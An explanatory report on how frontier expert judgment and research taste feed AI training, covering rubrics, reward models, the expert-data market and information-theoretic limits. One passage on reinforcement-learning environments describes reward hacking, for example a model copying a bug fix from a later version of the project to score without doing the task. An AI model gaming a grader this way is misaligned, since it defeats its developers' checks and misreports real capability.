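# Frontier expert judgment and research taste as training data for AI

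## What is frontier expert judgment, and why would AI training need it?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on the judgment of specialists. For example, a physicist writes a hard problem and its solution, or a doctor reads two answers to a medical question and marks the better one. Expert data means the problems, answers, grades, rankings and rubrics (written lists of grading criteria) that specialists produce for training or testing models. AI companies buy a lot of this data, and much of it concerns questions whose answers somebody already knows.

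A frontier judgment concerns a question that the existing record does not settle, such as whether an untested idea will work. People still make most of these judgments. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reports that models are progressing quickly on the later steps of scientific work while humans choose the problems. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment in which the evaluator METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Whether models could take over this part of research depends on what they can learn from, which in turn depends on how training works.

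### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers run a language model over a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to whatever word comes next. Predicting a chemistry paper well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so the model picks up knowledge as it learns to predict. After pretraining, the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on sample questions with good answers. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on about 10,000 such examples, according to Lambert's textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

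Up to this point the model only imitates. Learning from preferences goes further by drawing on people's ability to judge what they often could not easily produce or define. A talk that accompanies Lambert's book, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the example of two backflips. Most viewers can pick the better one, though few could write a formula for it. Similarly, a chemist who sees two proposed routes to a molecule can mark one as more sensible without devising a third. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

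No company can put a person behind every answer that a model produces in training. Developers instead use the human rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people would prefer. It can score new answers that no person has seen, as Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides, explains. The developers then adjust the language model to maximize the average of

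r(x, y) − β × D

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the weight of that penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human preference. A language model that drifts too far can find answers that score well and are bad.

Some tasks need no human preferences because a program can compare a final answer with the known one, run code against tests, or check a proof line by line. The score from such a check is called a verifiable reward. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, used verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts at the end of training, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon made them central to training its R1 reasoning model. In a common version of the method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes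 the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

Models can also replace human judges by producing grades, rankings or critiques, called AI feedback, that developers use to train the same model or another. AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback. Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the latest models is not public. Apart from rankings, he writes, human effort now goes mainly into writing prompts and hard tasks at the edge of what models can do.

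### What the specialist contributes

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test set that OpenAI built, shows the specialist's part most clearly. A training set could take the same form. OpenAI recruited 42 former medalists and national coaches from the international science olympiads to write problems with short answers. One physics problem asks where a small third mass would stay at rest relative to two masses that circle each other. The answer is −R(1 + 5α/12), where R is the distance between the two masses and α is one mass's share of their total. Software can check this answer because it is a single expression. If an OpenAI model solved a draft problem, the writer had to change the problem.

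For longer research questions, which have no one-line answer, 45 scientists each wrote a problem, a worked solution and a 10-point rubric. A model grades the answers, and a score of at least seven points counts as success. One chemistry rubric deals with phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped compounds. An answer earns a full point for explaining that the traditional synthesis forms all the bridging nitrogen atoms at once and so gives chemists little control over those positions. It earns half a point for mentioning the method's limits without that detail.

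Such a rubric can also serve as a training signal, meaning any information that tells a model during training which of its outputs are better. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight w and let a judge model mark it as met (c = 1) or unmet (c = 0). The reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Suppose an answer meets an essential criterion of weight 1.0 and an important one of weight 0.7, but misses an optional one of weight 0.3. Its reward is 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. A verifiable reward is the special case in which the only criterion is that the answer matches the known one. Training can also combine rubrics with verifiable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes mathematical training in which rubrics penalize spurious reasoning that a right-or-wrong check would accept.

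Experts don't need to write every rubric. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical conversations, human-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8% on a health benchmark, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer and 32.0% for rubrics that a model wrote without one. Writing the criteria was apparently easy to automate, but the knowledge of what a good answer contains was harder to replace.

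A small amount of expert judgment can also guide a much larger amount of training. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues, all at the investment company Vanguard, asked specialists to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain each grade. They turned the explanations into a rubric, checked a judge model's scores against the specialists' grades, and then used the judge to grade the rest of training. Search results improved by up to 6% over training with a simple hit-or-miss reward. But the training questions came from a general-knowledge dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about fields where expertise is rare.

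### Know-how, unsolved problems and research taste

People who call for "frontier expertise" in training data can mean any of three things, and models would have to acquire each differently.

One kind of frontier expert judgment is unpublished know-how. Experienced investors, surgeons and laboratory scientists know things that they have never written down and perhaps could not. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from the hedge fund Bridgewater, argues that the judgments that matter most are often the hardest to articulate. Instructions to a model can include only what an expert can put into words, so the fund trained models on a dataset meant to reflect its investors' judgment. Although this know-how is missing from the public record, a company can pay the people who have it to label examples.

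Specialists have a sense of how to work on an unsolved problem in their field, even though they have no answer to sell. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics and describes what a solver must do without a known target: decide which direction is productive, work out what evidence would complete the argument, and notice when a plausible derivation leaves a case untreated. It selects problems whose proposed solutions are comparatively easy to check. Even so, four AI judges disagreed about the same 82 submissions from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, accepting 15, 13, 9 and 9 of them as complete solutions.

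Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, the AI researcher Chris Olah contrasts taste with technique, the skill of carrying out the work, and thinks taste is probably harder to develop. Taste also differs from know-how, since a technician who can get an unreliable instrument to work may have no opinion about what to measure with it. Researchers who test models for taste usually test only part of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) supplies the research problem and measures only how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. Kanke studies judgments about which experiments are worth running, made before anyone knows the outcomes.

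A small project from Kanke's study illustrates all these parts. AI agents read a new paper on language models and proposed inexpensive follow-up experiments. Four of them, working separately, all chose to ask whether a model's own prediction errors damage the text it goes on to generate more than random errors of the same size. Choosing that question was a matter of taste, since the paper would have supported many others. The choice was reasonable because, if a model's own errors do more damage, tests that inject random errors understate the damage.

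When designing its experiment, each agent next had to fix in advance how large a difference would count as a positive result. Three chose 5 percentage points and the fourth chose 8. The three experiments with the lower threshold met it, and the fourth fell short. Somebody then had to interpret the fourth result. It was a failure by the threshold set in advance, but the three AI reviewers who examined the evidence took all four results as support for the hypothesis. If they were right, the 8-point threshold was a flaw in the design, and missing it was not evidence against the idea.

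### Judgments without an answer key

Ordinary expert data is trustworthy because someone can check it. In FrontierScience, at least two other specialists reviewed every research problem, and the team discarded any question on which the writer and a reviewer could not agree. That rule is sensible for an exam, but it would discard much of the frontier judgment one wants to collect, because competent people often disagree about an untested idea and nobody can yet show who is right.

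The answer may come later, when someone runs the experiment or finishes the proof. But usually only the ideas that someone thought worth trying get tested, so the record contains little about the ones researchers passed over. Kanke avoided this problem by having all 415 proposed experiments attempted, including those the agents had ranked last. Each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on a single graphics processor, and the same approach can't be used for projects that take years.

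Paying experts for their opinions in the meantime produces a training signal. A reward model trained on those opinions learns to predict which ideas experts will approve of, but those ideas may not succeed.

### The case for people and the case for models

On one view, frontier judgment must keep coming from people who work at the frontier. The published record leaves out most failed attempts and most of what specialists know from practice, so a model trained on it has the same gaps. Using a second model as the grader may not help, because it learned from much the same text. In some of the failed solutions that Li and colleagues examined, the checks contained the same mathematical error they should have caught.

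Automatic checks can't evaluate the choice of a research direction because, as *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* points out, that choice comes before any reliable short-term objective exists. Even where a check exists, a model learns from it only if some attempts succeed. Bansal and colleagues consider a problem that a model solves one time in ten. If the model makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 43% of cases, so every attempt gets the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. For a problem that the model solves one time in a hundred, the same formula gives 92%. An expert who can tell a promising failure from a hopeless one can provide a training signal in these cases. Consistent with this, the forum post *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* observes that models have improved steadily at proving theorems and writing code but have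 lagged at long-term research taste. On this view, models will keep needing new expert judgment, because whatever experts teach them stops being the frontier.

The opposing view starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find, which Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, calls one of the most important ideas in AI. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking doesn't have to involve a person who already knows the answer. An AI system has proved that the equations for a fluid under a smooth external force can break down in finite time, and the proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. In empirical fields, experiments can provide the check. Human researchers acquired their taste by trying things and seeing what happened, over a few dozen projects in a career, whereas a model could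 run thousands of small experiments and learn from all of them. It has also read more widely than any specialist, and may see a connection between two fields that no single expert would.

The problem of rare successes also doesn't arise in many experiments, because they return a number rather than a pass or fail. A slightly better attempt then earns a slightly better score without an expert's help. Where experts are needed, the Vanguard experiment suggests that a hundred of their judgments might be enough to start with.

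Scale AI's *Era of Experience* takes a position between these two. It agrees with the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton that AI must learn beyond existing human knowledge, but argues that learning from interaction with the world adds to human data rather than replacing it. Scale AI sells human data, so it has a financial stake in the answer.

Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how quickly results come back. When they come back within hours, outcomes can probably teach a model a good deal, and in TasteVal the best model already matches the best human experts with less than half the computing. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately built tasks with quick feedback and easy checks, and they chose the problem for the model. Someone who decides which problem a laboratory should spend three years on gets feedback perhaps ten times in a career. It is an open question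 whether judgment learned on fast problems would carry over to such decisions, or whether models would have to learn from people who have made them.

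## What do AI companies buy from experts, and what does the spending show?

AI companies buy much of their expert data from intermediaries, which recruit specialists, organize their work and sell the results. Four of the best known are the American companies Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Scale AI. The industry's sales have grown very quickly, but whether this shows that AI is short of expert judgment depends on what the customers are buying.

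### The work and the pay

凤凰网's Chinese-language report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes how a writer called Katya came to work for Mercor after AI had taken over much of her previous field, content marketing. An automated interviewer questioned her about her résumé, and she agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people inventing questions that chatbot users might ask. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

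Other contractors judge a model's output. They might use a rubric to grade its draft of a legal brief or a financial memo, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. Fortune found advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, and Mercor claimed an average of $86. Surge AI recruits through a subsidiary, Data Annotation. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work in August 2026, and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, a rate its chief executive, Brendan Foody, discussed in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Some people earn far more, judging by the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

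The sellers also have to check the work. Surge tests applicants on sample tasks, hides quizzes in the real work and has people review the results. In 2022 it re-examined a Google dataset of online comments labelled by emotion and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. For example, workers in India had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge sells careful labelling, so it had an interest in finding mistakes, but that label is hard to defend. A newer worry is that contractors will have a chatbot do the work, leaving customers to pay expert rates for AI feedback.

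### From labels to simulated workplaces

The Google dataset came from an older kind of data work, in which people without special training labelled large amounts of data, often for about $5 an hour in poorer countries. Between 2022 and 2024, developers put more effort into training models on rankings and sample answers, so they needed people who could tell a correct answer from one that was only plausible. By June 2025, Foody was saying that demand had begun to shift from academics to working doctors, lawyers and bankers, who could test a model on the real tasks of their jobs. This claim, recorded in TBPN Digest's interview summary *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025), also served Mercor's commercial interests.

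The newest product is the reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workplace in which a model can practise. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use such environments. One example is a copy of a financial data terminal. The model has to find the five-year compound annual growth rate for a list of companies, which is

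(final value / initial value)^(1/5) − 1

and software compares its figures with the correct ones. In other environments the grader runs tests on computer code, or a second model applies a rubric. The expert's judgment goes into the choice of the task and the design of the grader. After that, the grader can score as many attempts as the developer cares to run.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like the office chat program Slack. The buyer also pays for computing. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task, so even a cheap task wastes money if the model learns nothing from it.

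Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might copy the fix from a later version of the project. Builders often need many revisions to close such loopholes.

The older labelling companies have moved into this business. Surge now markets environments as its biggest product, according to Contrary Research. Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Mercor's latest funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

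### Who sells, and how much

Mercor has the most detailed public figures. The Information, which saw the company's financial documents, put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Gross revenue means everything customers pay, including what Mercor passes on to contractors. Contractors receive about two thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report. That leaves Mercor with roughly $205 million.

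Two thirds of $614 million is $409 million. At Mercor's claimed average of $86 an hour, that would pay for roughly 4.8 million hours of expert time in six months, the full-time work of fewer than 5,000 people. Mercor says about 30,000 people work through it each week, so they would average about six hours each.

News stories more often quote annualized revenue, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports Foody's claim that Mercor's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June. Sacra's *Mercor*, another profile for investors, estimates that it reached $3 billion by the end of October. In November, Mercor announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion. Part of the money went toward buying shares from employees, but Mercor has not said how much.

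| Company | Revenue | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million, gross | First half of 2026 | Company documents seen by The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion, gross, annualized | End of October 2026 | Estimate by Sacra |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion, gross, annualized | 2026 | Two people familiar with its finances, cited by The Information |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Company figure, given by Contrary Research |
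| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Figure given by Contrary Research |

Handshake started as a job site for college graduates. Its annualized revenue from AI training grew from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. The figure was $550 million in January 2026. Surge has not published a revenue figure since 2024.

Scale AI expected sales of $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (ddkang). But in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with it. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that some of Mercor's growth came from customers who had left Scale. Mercor in turn lost Meta's business after a security breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

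But customers switching suppliers can't explain all the growth. Surge and Scale together took in about $2.1 billion in 2024, when Mercor was tiny and Handshake had not entered the business. If the estimates are right, Mercor and Handshake alone now sell at a rate of about $4 billion a year.

Estimates of the whole market vary widely. *A Stargate for Data* (willdepue) puts sales by all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, which fits the company figures, and predicts more than $100 billion by 2030. A slide talk described by AI Engineer (2026) gives $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each AI company but does not make clear what that includes. Contrary Research reaches $35 billion to $70 billion by assuming that AI companies spend 10% to 20% as much on data as on computing, but the percentage comes from the head of a company that sells data.

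Estimates also differ on how data costs compare with computing costs. Barber and Denain expect spending on computing to far exceed spending on environments. They cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, whereas Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. ddkang estimates that human data costs more than computing, but compares only the later stages of training. Both could be right, since a research budget also pays for pretraining and for experiments that never lead to a product.

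### From spending to scarcity

The companies with the strongest models are among the biggest customers. Mercor has told potential investors that its top clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies have so far been buying more, though they should be the first to stop if better models could already replace the experts. The top six Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to Contrary Research. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027.

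willdepue argues that data becomes more valuable as models improve, because the last few gaps can decide whether a system does a whole job or only most of it. Suppose that a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. It completes the job without a mistake in only 37% of cases. If expert data raises the success rate per step to 99.9%, the figure rises to 90%. willdepue adds that no improvement in learning can recover facts that nobody wrote down.

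In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same purchases. AI companies were paying to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this was pointless if models would soon learn such things on the job, as people do, and that human-level AI was not close if they wouldn't. His example was a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next task will be different too.

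Dwarkesh thought AI companies must expect their models to keep generalizing poorly, because they pay to teach them how to make a consultant's slides. He considered the objection that companies need this laborious training only to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn better, but he answered that an AI researcher doesn't need to know how to make slides.

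I think this is too strong a conclusion to draw from the purchases, since a company may train its model to make slides just because customers will pay for them this year.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that AI companies concentrate on tasks that are valuable and easy to measure, as office tasks often are. An employer who hires a quick learner may still prefer one who already knows Excel. Practice in many different environments may also teach a model to learn new tasks faster. Developers could test this by checking whether models trained in more environments need less help with software they have never seen.

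A reader commenting on willdepue's essay raises a different objection. As private know-how becomes more valuable, the firms that have it will be less willing to let AI companies collect it. AI companies would then have to build models that learn inside a customer's business and leave the knowledge there. Expertise would remain valuable, but the trade in expert data would shrink.

There is also little sign of a shortage of experts. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the hard part is managing them and controlling quality. At Mercor, experts' share of the revenue seems to be falling, whereas a shortage would be expected to raise it. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030, according to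 茄子. Part of the change may come from selling more software, which needs fewer contractor hours.

High prices can also reflect exclusivity. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, point out that data is nonrival, meaning that one company can use it without leaving less for another. A seller can therefore sell the same environment several times. Customers who want it to themselves pay four to five times as much for an advantage over competitors, even though the experts do no additional work.

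Spending on tests of finished models is weaker evidence of what models need to learn from than spending on training. Demand for environments seems to be mostly for training, since an employee at one startup estimated that customers ask for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. Tests may account for more of the spending by the ordinary businesses that Mercor now wants as customers, because Mercor first builds each business a test based on its own standards, and any further training starts from the results.

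Even a real shortage may not last. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo doubts that the data companies have lasting protection against competitors and suggests that their best period may soon end. Some customers have already found substitutes. Cohere stopped buying from Surge in 2023 and moved the work in-house, and Meta relied heavily on AI to create and label data for its Llama 4 model. Neither case shows that expert judgment had become unnecessary, and Cohere still needed people to do the work.

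Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, but their spending could still grow. At June's annualized rate of $2 billion, their 91% share comes to about $1.8 billion. If that share fell to a third, they would still be spending more with Mercor than they do now as long as its total revenue exceeded about $5.5 billion. The forecast also helped Mercor raise money from investors who worried about its dependence on a few customers.

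In the November announcement, Foody wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on inference, the running of trained models, as on employees' salaries. Those salaries exclude payments to contractors, so Mercor could still spend more on experts than on AI. If its staff of about 400 earn an average of $250,000, salaries cost $100 million a year and inference costs $300 million. At June's rate, contractors would receive about $1.3 billion a year. Even with twice as many employees, inference would cost less than half as much as the contractors. Foody credits the AI spending with making Mercor's own team better at their jobs, and he does not claim that it replaces specialists' judgments.

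### How much of it concerns open questions?

No published figure shows what share of spending on expert data goes to open research questions or to AI research. Sellers mostly advertise ordinary professional work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 923 occupations and counts how many of their tasks existing AI tests cover, which indicates where the company sees its market. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and one thought that demand for mathematics might be shrinking.

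A few products come closer to the frontier. Surge has a test of research-level mathematics and says that its experts include winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The environment company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for AI research tasks, including one to have a model train a small language model as quickly as possible. That task suits an environment because a clock can measure success, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether training speed is the right thing to study.

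The way buyers choose tasks also disfavors open questions. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128. Some buyers might include tasks that the model always fails at first, since it may learn to solve them later, but one founder wanted a second person to solve any such task independently to prove that it was possible. An unsolved problem can't meet that requirement, and neither can an expert's opinion about which approach looks promising.

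AI companies have good reasons not to buy judgments about AI research from outsiders. They already employ people with the expertise, and outside contractors could reveal what they are working on. Barber and Denain report that companies have been building more environments themselves, partly for these reasons. The cost then appears as salaries and computing. Epoch AI divides spending at three AI companies into computing, staff and other expenses, with no category for expert data, and it can't separate out Anthropic's staff costs. A company could therefore invest heavily in its researchers' judgment without affecting the sellers' revenue.

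Researchers' everyday records could be a particularly useful source. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history* describes how Anthropic's researchers work inside a tool that automatically records their reasoning, detours and outcomes. Biologists have nothing similar, because they reason in hallways and at the bench and get their results weeks later somewhere else. Magas' *Experimental Attempts in Electronic Lab Notebooks* reports that public datasets of experimental attempts, including failed ones, remain scarce even though many laboratories now keep electronic notebooks.

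TechSpot reports that failed startups already sell their internal chats, emails and source code to AI developers. One company that closed, cielo24, received "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to a Forbes report quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. No similar contract for researchers' logs or experts' judgments on unsolved problems appears to be public. But Surge and its customers work under confidentiality agreements, so such contracts could exist without outsiders knowing.

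## Can a model trained on existing knowledge judge beyond it, in principle?

If developers could train frontier judgment into a model from existing text, they would have less reason to keep buying it from specialists. A theorem of information theory shows that processing data can't add information about the world that the data lacks, but this restricts such training less than it seems to.

### The data-processing inequality

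Let W be the facts a question is about, such as whether an untested drug works. Let D be the training record, meaning everything the model learned from, and let M be the model's judgment. The argument assumes that W can affect M only through D. That is, researchers write down some of what they observe, and the model learns about the facts only from their writing.

The mutual information between W and D is

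I(W; D) = H(W) − H(W | D)

where H(W) is the uncertainty about W before anyone looks at the record and H(W | D) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an uncertainty of one bit. The data-processing inequality states that

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this limit holds for any processing, deterministic or random. Longer training and more careful reasoning can't get around it.

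Suppose a drug has an even chance of working and nothing in the record bears on whether it will. Both quantities are then zero, and even the most intelligent model will be right half the time. Now suppose the record makes one outcome 80% likely for each drug of some kind. I(W; D) is then about 0.28 bits, and no model can be right about such drugs more than 80% of the time. A model that overlooks some of the evidence may do worse.

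An expert who had read only the same papers would face the same 80% limit. Experts can do better if they have seen something the papers leave out, such as their own laboratory's failed attempts. Adding the experts' labels, E, to the record raises the limit by I(W; E | D), the information the labels carry about W beyond what D contains. Labels from experts who know only the published record don't raise the limit, though they may help a model get closer to it.

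The inequality still allows a model to learn much that no contributor knew. Suppose a plant biologist reports that a compound blocks a certain enzyme, and a veterinary journal reports that a parasite can't live without that enzyme. Together, the papers make the compound worth testing against the parasite, even if nobody has read both. That information is already in D, so a model could find it. The limit also applies to the record as a whole, not to each contributor, so noisy reports from a thousand people may together settle a fact that no single report does.

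The assumption fails once the model takes in new observations. If it runs an experiment with result O, the limit rises to I(W; D, O). *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this idea to self-training, in which a model learns from text it generated. Improvement can continue as long as an outside source, such as a proof checker or an environment, provides information about the task that the model doesn't yet have. A separate teacher model can also be such a source, but if it learned from the same record, it can't take the student beyond what the record implies.

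Without any outside signal, each round of self-training only processes information the model already has, so its information about the world can only stay the same or shrink. It does sometimes shrink. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, models collapse when developers train each generation only on synthetic text, but remain stable when developers add that text to the real data.

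### Mathematics is limited by computation

The inequality hardly limits what a model can work out in mathematics. The axioms and rules of inference fit on a few pages, and they determine whether a given statement has a proof. Once D includes them, no uncertainty about that question remains in the information-theoretic sense. If mathematicians don't know the answer, it is because nobody has yet done the necessary reasoning, not because they lack an observation. AI proofs of open problems, such as the one about fluid equations, therefore don't violate the inequality.

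Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. For an observer with limited computing power, the results of thousands of hours of processing are much more informative than the rules of chess. By standard measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because a short program can describe both the rules and the learning method. Those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out perfect play from the rules.

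The same team proposes a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 on-or-off cells after 48 rounds of a simple updating rule. With one rule, the models quickly learned the pattern and then had nothing more to learn. Another rule produced results so irregular that the models made no progress. A third produced partly regular structures, and the models kept improving. Computation can turn a short rule into a lot of useful training material, but some rules produce only noise.

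In this respect, much AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine. The code, the data and the random seed largely determine the result of a training run, so a model with all three and enough computing power can find out the result by running it. A drug's safety depends on facts about human bodies that no feasible computation can supply. Even in mathematics, though, the axioms don't determine which theorems are worth proving.

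### When nine judges are worth two

Averaging the judgments in a record can extract more than any one contributor knew, if the contributors make different mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns an odd number of independent judges, each right more than half the time. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that the majority becomes more accurate as judges join, with its accuracy approaching 100%.

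For nine judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when at least five of them are. The probability is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9, or about 73%

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from nine. Now suppose that on half of the questions all nine share one judge's verdict, perhaps because they learned it from the same textbook. On those questions the majority is right only 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy is

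0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 73% ≈ 67%

Half the benefit of voting has disappeared. Adding more judges can't fully restore it, because even an unlimited number would be wrong together on 40% of the shared questions, which caps their accuracy at 80%.

Under a standard formula, n correlated judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the nine judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones.

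Panels of AI judges come close to this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

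In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it still outperformed each of its members. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

Model graders may share more errors as they improve. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A developer who trains a model on other models' grades should therefore treat agreement among them as much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent graders. On an open research question, the developer can't measure how correlated the graders' errors are, because that requires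 knowing which verdicts were wrong.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Some models outperform everyone who produced their training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of online chess games. The records contained only the moves and outcomes, so the models had to learn the rules from them. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of around 1500.

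They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable output almost every time. Suppose three out of five players find the right move in a position and the other two each make a different mistake. A model that imitates them exactly plays the right move 60% of the time. At low temperature it plays that move nearly always, as if the five players had voted. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealized setting, a model that exactly imitates a group of experts never scores higher than the best of them, because its score is their average. Choosing the most probable move can remove that limit.

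Low temperature can also combine experts with different strengths. For example, one player might be perfect in openings and guess in endgames, while a second does the reverse. If each position offers ten moves and half of the positions are openings, each player is right 55% of the time. In any position, an equal mixture of the two gives the right move a probability of 55% and each other move 5%, so a model that always picks the most probable move is always right. But this works only because the player who is weaker in that position guesses at random. If that player always chose the same bad move, the good move and the bad one would each have a probability of 50%, so neither would be the most probable.

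The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The team attributes this to stronger players' moves varying less, which leaves fewer individual errors to average out. This is discouraging for frontier judgment, where the contributors are few and often have similar training. If most of a field wrongly thinks an approach is hopeless, a model that follows the majority will be more consistently wrong than some of the people it learned from. The team claims only that averaging removes errors, not that it produces solutions no expert could devise.

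*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this removal of errors from two other ways a model can surpass its sources: selecting the right expert for each question, and generalizing to questions no single expert could answer. The researchers tested these on simulated experts who each knew part of a web of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped.

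A student can also surpass its teacher by combining what it is taught with skills it already has. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which a strong model has difficult, general skills from pretraining, and a weaker teacher supplies an easier but specialized one. A specialist who trains a model therefore doesn't have to be better than the model at everything. But too much teaching can undo the student's advantage. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a larger student outperformed its teacher only when it saw a limited amount of the teacher's output. With enough output, the student matched the teacher, including its mistakes.

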